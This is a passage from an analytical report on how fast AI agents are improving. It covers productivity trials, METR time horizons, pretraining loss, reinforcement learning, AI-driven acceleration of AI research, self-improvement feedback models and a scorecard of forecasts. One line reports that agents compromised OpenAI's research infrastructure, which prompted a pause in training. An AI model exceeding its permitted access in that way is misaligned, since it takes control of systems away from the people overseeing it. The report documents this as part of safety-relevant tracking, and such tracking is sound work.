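Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR still believes developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. It also thinks the trial probably understated the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from it. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

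A trial can miss a large effect if a developer leaves out even one task that AI would greatly speed up. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial shows no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers didn't finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and found a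 speed-up of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favour high speed-ups, so 20% is best read as a generous estimate.

METR now calls this trial design unreliable in its *Progress Report* (2026). It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and analysis of records of agents' work. Asking developers how much time they save would be easier, but METR's first trial found that such estimates could be quite unreliable. The same doubt applies to a survey at OpenAI in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. Staff there clearly value the agents, but the survey doesn't measure how much more they produce by using them.

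### When people judge the whole result

An agent can pass every automatic test and still produce work that nobody wants to use. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench. They might well have rejected the Pylint repair described at the start, which passed its tests but may have had side effects.

Rejections reduce the 80% horizon in the same way as impossible tasks. If maintainers rejected one in five passing changes regardless of task length, an agent that passed every test on easy tasks would only just reach 80% on them and would fall short on anything harder. Some rejected changes may need only a few minutes of repair, though.

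In 2025, Kwa and colleagues listed five ways METR's tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks are scored automatically, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom ruins the task, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The critic Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, argues that these differences make METR's headline figure almost meaningless. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the longer tasks, and Witkin thinks that should have been the main result.

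Witkin also objects to how METR timed people. METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. In a small sample of recordings, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Both the pay scheme and this extra time would make tasks look longer than they are.

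These are good reasons to distrust the exact length of a horizon, but not to discard the chart, as Witkin advises. One reader replied that the chart should clearly change our views to some degree, and that the sensible question is how much. Witkin argues that the errors may distort the trend too. This is possible, but the doubling time barely changed in the variations that ErnestScribbler could test. In OpenAI's workplace data, success on researchers' own tasks also rose over the same months, which is some evidence that the chart tracks something real.

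### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from how people build and use benchmarks. Hong and colleagues point out that many are designed to compare new models with older ones, not with people, and that developers sometimes train models for a particular test. The rest comes from features of real work that tests tend to leave out.

Tests give agents more of the context they need than real work does. A test puts everything the agent needs in the instructions or the files, but an employee relies on things nobody wrote down, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design or which customer will complain. An agent without that knowledge has to find it, ask for it, or guess. Agents can sometimes overcome this. OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams there had held office hours to help researchers with such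 problems, but attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents seem to do well with unfamiliar systems if they can read the code and logs and try things out.

Unclear goals are harder to fix. A researcher who asks an agent to monitor a training run knows what problems it should look for, but one who asks which experiment to run next may not be able to say what a good answer would be. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, and people decided which ideas and results to pursue. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

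Someone also has to check the agent's work. If a person would take T hours to do a task and an agent succeeds with probability p, delegating it saves p × T hours on average, minus the time spent explaining the task and checking the result. This assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the person then does the whole task. At October's success rates, delegating a three-hour task saves time only if explaining and checking take less than about 83 minutes (46% of three hours). For a six-hour task, the limit is about 126 minutes (35% of six hours). Delegating longer tasks can therefore save more time, even though agents fail at them more often, as long as they don't take much longer to check.

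Mistakes do more harm when checking misses them. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Mathematics is unusually well suited to checking, and many of the results came with formal versions that a computer can verify. An equally small mistake in a business plan might go unnoticed until the company had spent the money.

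Organisations also have to change how they work. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Johnston and colleagues found that adoption was lower and more uneven outside the company, where a little over 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at some point each week. Someone running several agents has to divide the work, set rules for what the agents may change, and decide who approves the result. A firm that gives its staff an agent but keeps every approval step may see little benefit, however capable the agent is.

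### Will organisations or capabilities set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they want institutions to use the time to reform. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by METR's finding that models fall short on tasks calling for judgement.

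Agents have advanced quickly at work, not just on tests, and this is the strongest evidence against waiting for slow organisations. OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means it completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The 26% is rough, because the index weights tasks by the time they would take a human and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even 13% would be a large increase in six months.

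But OpenAI and Anthropic are about as favourable a setting as agents will find. Their employees understand the tools, much of their work is software, and their managers are eager to reorganise around AI. A hospital or a local council has none of these advantages. The rapid gains at the two companies are therefore strong evidence that improvements on tests reach the workplace quickly when an organisation is ready for them. These gains are consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' argument that most organisations aren't ready and will take time to become so.

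The claim that the chasm is growing is more open to challenge. OpenAI's figures cover only tasks whose outcomes it could establish, so they don't show whether agents' performance on open-ended work is falling further behind. The growth in long requests from Codex users outside OpenAI doesn't settle the question either, because it measures what people ask agents to do and not how often the agents succeed. To find out, an employer outside the AI industry would have to give agents the same sample of its ordinary work every few months and have experienced staff judge the results.

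## What is driving the improvement, and could it slow?

Agents are improving because of stronger base models, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, more computation while they work, better scaffolds, and the use of AI in AI research. From 2023 to late 2025, most of OpenAI's gains seem to have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning after pretraining. In 2026, its base models began improving quickly again, and the use of AI in research sped up work enough to affect estimates of how fast Anthropic is progressing. Several limits could slow this progress over the next few years, but none has visibly done so yet.

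### Stronger base models

A base model is what developers have after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual test is how well it predicts text it has never seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a sample, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

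L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers' other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted trend lines to the loss figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since February, by about 0.156 a year. This means the typical probability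 a model gives to the right token now rises by about 17% a year, up from about 2%.

Better base models seem to have contributed little to OpenAI's earlier gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. METR's time horizons rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so most of that increase must have come from what developers did after pretraining. Pretraining research may still have helped by producing equally good base models that take less compute to run, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a model heavily.

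The recent fall in loss may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 similarly. Nine months at the new pace lowers loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace. A two-year delay can therefore explain the fall only if the old pace was abnormally slow, as gw believes. If so, part of the faster pace comes from catching up and won't last.

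The measurement might also be misleading. OpenAI had little unseen code to test on, and the way its models split text into tokens has changed, which affects the score. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. Kaplan (2026) has since published a loss curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

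Loss can improve faster without agents improving equally fast. Two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend to match the one in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, though that explanation is still only a hypothesis. Loss measures only prediction, while a benchmark score also depends on how much a model gains from reasoning at length, so one can improve faster than the other.

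### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Predicting text teaches a model a great deal about what finished work looks like. Reinforcement learning lets it practise doing the work. In a simple version, a model attempts the same task many times and a program gives each run a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then compares each run with the average:

A = r − r̄

Here r is the run's reward and r̄ is the average reward for all runs at that task. Training makes everything the model wrote in that run more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

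The reward is sparse: a run of several hundred steps gets one number at the end, which doesn't show which steps helped. It can still teach a model to recover from errors, because helpful steps appear more often in runs that pass. Suppose 100 runs hit the same error. In 80 of them, the agent repeats the failed command and never passes. In the other 20, it reads the error message and tries something else, and 10 of those pass. The average reward is 0.1, so A is −0.1 for each run that repeated the command and averages +0.4 for those that tried something else. Training therefore makes the model more likely to try something else, although nobody labelled that as the right response.

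The correct fix differs from task to task, but reading the error message helps with most tasks, so training on thousands of them strengthens that habit. This is consistent with METR's comparison of failed runs, in which o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4.

The method works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. If it passes once in 10,000 runs, a batch of eight will almost always contain only failures, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing. If a stronger base model passes once in 20 runs, a batch of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one success. Better pretraining therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

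Code and mathematics suit this method because computers can grade the results quickly. If a test takes a minute, a thousand computers can grade a million runs in under 17 hours. An expert who needs an hour for each run would take about 500 working years. Developers can use an AI grader instead of an expert, but training then rewards whatever the grader scores highly, and AI graders passed far too many attempts at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

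### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the older data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. This is a better test than checking which curve best fits all the data in hindsight, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

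| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | Unusual machine-learning problems | No sign of it |

Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a speed-up there means a shorter doubling time.

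On the three measures that sped up, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on some measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

It's unclear from the timing which change caused the acceleration, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, used more computation on each answer, and began training models to reason before answering, all within the same few months. The WeirdML benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If progress came mainly from general intelligence, WeirdML scores should have sped up too, but they didn't. This evidence is thin, but it fits Epoch's caution that the acceleration may not extend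 far beyond programming and mathematics.

### More computation while working

An agent can use extra computation to reason for longer, check its work, or make several attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, eight attempts give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, and 16 give 97%. The second eight attempts use as much computation as the first eight but add only 14 percentage points. Real agents gain less than this because they tend to fail the same tasks each time.

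If progress relied on spending ever more per task on inference (running a finished model), it would eventually become unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this isn't the main explanation. A reader of the post suggested checking whether the cost of runs was doubling faster than time horizons. If horizons rise from two hours to 16 and the cost of a run also rises eightfold, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. If the cost of a run rises 64-fold instead, each hour costs eight times as much.

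### Scaffolds, memory and teams

Better scaffolds can produce large gains on particular tasks, as OpenAI's scaffold did on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles. They probably explain much less of the long-term trend, since newer models repair software well with little more than a command line. Developers can also train a model inside a scaffold, so that the model learns to do what designers once had to build into the scaffold.

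Memory matters more as jobs outgrow the context window, because an agent that keeps good notes doesn't have to rediscover why an earlier approach failed. But notes don't change the model's weights, so they do little to make it more skilled at the next job.

Teams of agents let users apply more computation to a job at once, but the benefit depends on how much of the work can happen in parallel. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day making no progress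 still adds a full day to the total.

### AI's help with AI research

AI research includes choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can help with all of these, and the better AI that results can help more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks mostly cover the software part of this work and give little evidence of how well AI can choose good ideas.

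In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so agents don't explain the whole increase. The system still needs a lot of human guidance.

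Anthropic tests each new model by having it try to make training code run faster. It reported speedups of about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. This is an ideal task for an agent because every attempt can be scored by timing the code. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

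The best evidence on whether this speeds up overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

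METR's public estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The scores are for well-specified tasks, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up less.

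It also matters whether Anthropic's progress has sped up lastingly or only jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump when Mythos arrived could fit the public models alone, but that unreleased models make this hard to believe. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fitted quite well. If that is right, next year's progress should be faster than before the jump, but less than twice as fast.

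METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate, rather than 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This partly answers an objection by popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, that progress on ECI sped up at least 18 months before coding tools helped researchers much. AI can't have caused that earlier speed-up, but it could still be the main cause of the current one.

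Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public can examine the index scores but has to trust METR on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR disclosed that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

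### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps.

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit a year, for a total of two. To reach four units with compute still contributing one, algorithms have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress must triple. If algorithms contributed more than compute to begin with, the factor is smaller, perhaps 2.5. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
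2. Algorithmic progress requires both labour and experiments, and experiments use compute. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to √(labour × compute). Tripling output with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now has to multiply labour by about ten.

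A factor of ten here is like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. This is much more useful than hiring nine more people per researcher, because ten people get in each other's way.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. If labour's share of the work were 70% rather than 50%, tripling algorithmic progress would take 4.8 times as much labour instead of nine. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people have misjudged such gains before. When Anthropic suggested that Mythos had raised productivity fourfold, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa was more cautious, estimating in July that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled researchers'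 productivity, according to METR's *Notes*. Cotra's calculation makes a large speed-up believable but doesn't confirm a tenfold one.

### What could slow agents down?

Developers have expanded reinforcement learning quickly by giving it a growing share of their training compute, which can't go on indefinitely. These invented figures show what happens when the share stops rising:

| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year |
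|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 40 times |
| 2 | 1,600 | 50% | 800 | 20 times |
| 3 | 6,400 | 50% | 3,200 | 4 times |

Total compute quadruples every year. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 20-fold a year, but only until its share of the total levels off, after which it grows fourfold. The post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in compute by the 2025 model Grok 4. If its growth then slowed, the period of faster growth would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

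So far, agents have done better than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have taken the best models to about eight hours by November 2026, but METR reported up to 27 hours, which the old pace would have reached about a year later. The tasks changed in between, so the comparison is rough. But horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months, so either reinforcement learning hasn't reached its limit or other improvements have made up for it. The recent gains in pretraining are an obvious candidate.

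Longer tasks also make training more expensive. A run that takes ten times as long may cost about ten times as much, but it still produces only one pass-or-fail result. If task lengths grow faster than computing power, developers will be able to complete fewer graded runs. Using the agents is also expensive. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using over $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay, or about $144,000 over 240 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.7 million a year. OpenAI can run its models at cost, but a customer paying those prices would need a very large gain in productivity to justify the expense.

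The supply of good training tasks is another limit. An agent learns most from tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A rough measure of how much it can learn from a task is p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. This is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate but only about 0.01 at 99%, so tasks lose nearly all their training value as models master them. Developers then need harder tasks that are solvable, quick to check and difficult to cheat on. AI can help write them, though METR rated one of the best models only borderline at designing evaluations, which requires similar skills.

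Open-ended work also produces results slowly. A coding agent can run its tests in minutes, but a company might take a year to learn whether a change of strategy worked. If an agent needs 50 rounds of practice and each takes a year, better grading won't help much. Developers can build simulations, but an agent trained in one will learn to exploit anything the simulation gets wrong.

Even AI research faces this delay. According to gw, outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so four runs that each build on the last would take at least a year, no matter how quickly agents did everything else. Chan and colleagues also mention compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate as agents handle the rest.

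Safety problems can interrupt research too. After discovering on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra because the model might have had critical hacking abilities. Computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. A restriction on one model can therefore redirect research without reducing it much.

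*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further over the next year. METR has seen the internal data, and its finding is evidence against an early slowdown. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR assessed well-specified tasks, where slow feedback does the least harm.

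### Faster automation or self-sustaining acceleration?

AI could soon take over AI research without setting off an explosive rise to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even if computing power stays fixed. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first claim and moderately more confident in the second.

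Self-sustaining acceleration depends on a loop. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. A simple growth model gives each link a strength:

- a is the number of times research labour doubles when AI capability doubles.
- b is the number of times total research effort doubles when labour doubles. Compute bottlenecks make it smaller.
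- c is the number of times capability doubles when the total effort ever spent on research doubles. It falls if good ideas become harder to find.

If a × b × c is more than 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If the product is less than 1, each takes longer. Suppose b is 0.5, c is 0.8, and the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling of capability | Time if a = 2 (product 0.8) | Time if a = 3 (product 1.2) |
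|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 7.1 months | 5.0 months |
| Third | 8.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Fourth | 10.1 months | 3.6 months |
| Fifth | 12.0 months | 3.0 months |

AI does all the research in both columns, but progress accelerates in only one. These strengths are invented, and real ones would change over time. In the right-hand column, for instance, b would probably fall as agents ran short of compute for experiments.

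Davidson thinks the link from better AI to more research labour is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour. The link from labour to total effort also looks somewhat stronger, because progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. That rules out the view that a fixed supply of compute makes extra labour nearly useless. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, especially if many new algorithms work only at larger scales. The link from effort to better AI looks a little stronger too, since some advances, such as reinforcement learning, gave more progress for the effort than expected. Davidson concludes that the outcome is still uncertain.

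Cotra is more worried, and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The weak point is the assumption that it will compound. A single year at twice the old pace could reflect either a strengthening feedback loop or a large one-off benefit from giving researchers good coding agents. Another year in which progress sped up again, with compute growing no faster than before, would be much better evidence for the loop.

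The loop might also improve some abilities far more than others. Agents that automate AI research can measure their progress on code, mathematics and training loss, so they would most easily improve in those areas, but superintelligence requires greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain. Acceleration could still matter without leading to superintelligence. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if the acceleration never becomes self-sustaining, and thinks society isn't ready for that.

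## Have agents improved faster than people expected?

Agents have improved faster than most forecasters expected. Experts' forecasts from 2022 were far too low. People who followed AI closely predicted 2025 much more accurately, though some of the most optimistic expected too much progress. During 2026, several of those optimists concluded that their forecasts were now too low.

### Forecasts and outcomes

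In 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) took part in a large forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers, including the odds they gave to the results AI later achieved. The institute now also runs LEAP, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in its *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes the LEAP experts' predictions for a programming benchmark.

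Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their predictions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes in detail how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), their group, the AI Futures Project, checked the scenario against what had happened.

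Individuals have also made forecasts that we can check. Ryan Greenblatt reviewed his own in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and Cotra did the same in March 2026. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed about when AI would match top human forecasters. AI has probably matched them now, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

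| Who | When | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Gold-level AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Scores AI later reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% chance | Reached | Too low |
| AI experts | 2022 | The same three scores | 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% chance | Reached | Too low |
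| AI Digest respondents (median) | Start of 2025 | RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest respondents | Start of 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest respondents | Start of 2025 | OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | Start of 2025 | Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% | Too low |
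| AI Digest respondents | Start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest respondents | Start of 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Greenblatt | Early 2025 | 50% time horizon by August 2025 | 8 hours seemed plausible | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too high |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
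| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly low |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Doubling time of horizons over the next two years | 170 days | About 110 days so far | Too slow |
| Silver | 2025 | When AI will match top forecasters | 10 to 15 years | Probably 2026 | Too slow |
| Cowen | 2025 | When AI will match top forecasters | 1 to 2 years | Probably 2026 | About right |
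| LEAP experts (median) | About the end of 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November, on harder tasks | Right or too low |
| Cotra | March 2026 | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | Up to 27 hours in November, on harder tasks | Probably too high |

An expert who gave something a 25% chance wasn't necessarily wrong if it happened. The experts' 2022 odds were below 50% on all three tests, which suggests they were too pessimistic. But the same improvements in language models raised all three scores, so this is weaker evidence than three separate surprises would be. The superforecasters' odds are harder to defend, because they were lower than the experts' on every test and gave the Olympiad result only about a one in 43 chance.

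The LEAP experts also did not expect the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one quarterly set of problems shortly after the survey closed.

The AI Digest respondents did much better, but they weren't typical of the public or even of experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task, at lower cost, by 2030. Their accuracy shows that people who expected rapid progress were about right for 2025, but most other people probably expected less.

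### Was Cotra too cautious?

Cotra's first forecast, made on January 14, 2026, had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The longest horizon had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would have reached a little under 20 hours by December. Her median was somewhat higher because growth might have sped up.

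In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra decided that her forecast had been "much too conservative", since she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She guessed that their time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below the March one, but it isn't directly comparable with either. Kinniment and colleagues measured it on a harder set of tasks, while both forecasts were about tasks like the old ones. If the new tasks are harder for an agent than old ones of the same length, the agent will have a shorter horizon on them.

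The growth rate gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. At one doubling every 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would have grown to about 68 hours by November. Reaching 27 hours instead would require a February starting point of about five. Opus 4.6 might have scored about five hours on the new tasks, in which case agents have far exceeded Cotra's January forecast. Or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high, since METR's interval went down to 5.3 hours, in which case the forecast was about right.

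METR can't easily settle this with its old tasks, because by May the best models could do nearly all of them. The November figure could also be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours if the errors in the human completion times are as large as those ErnestScribbler tested. Even 62 hours is well short of 100, so Cotra's March guess was probably too high for the tasks METR now uses.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

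Greenblatt had thought that 2025 might bring very fast progress, because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. By August, time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 210 days historically, but the large jump that had seemed plausible had not happened. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

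He reasoned partly that horizons would have to double every 96 days for agents to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and he gave that about a 25% chance. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, about 110 days, is much closer to 96 than to the 170 he expected. His forecast of horizon length has been more accurate. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, a doubling time of 170 days gives about 24 hours by November 2026. As with Cotra's forecast, it is hard to say how much of that accuracy comes from METR's move to harder tasks.

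Greenblatt later concluded that he had underestimated agents on a different kind of task, software work that is easy and cheap to check. He had expected their time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that it is around 20 times as long and says that well over 100 times is plausible.

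*AI 2027* also ran ahead of events in 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, it found that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Among the misses:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than the scenario had it.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, while the scenario's leading company got there in June.
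- AI sped up software research less than predicted, mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.
- The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, not three to nine.

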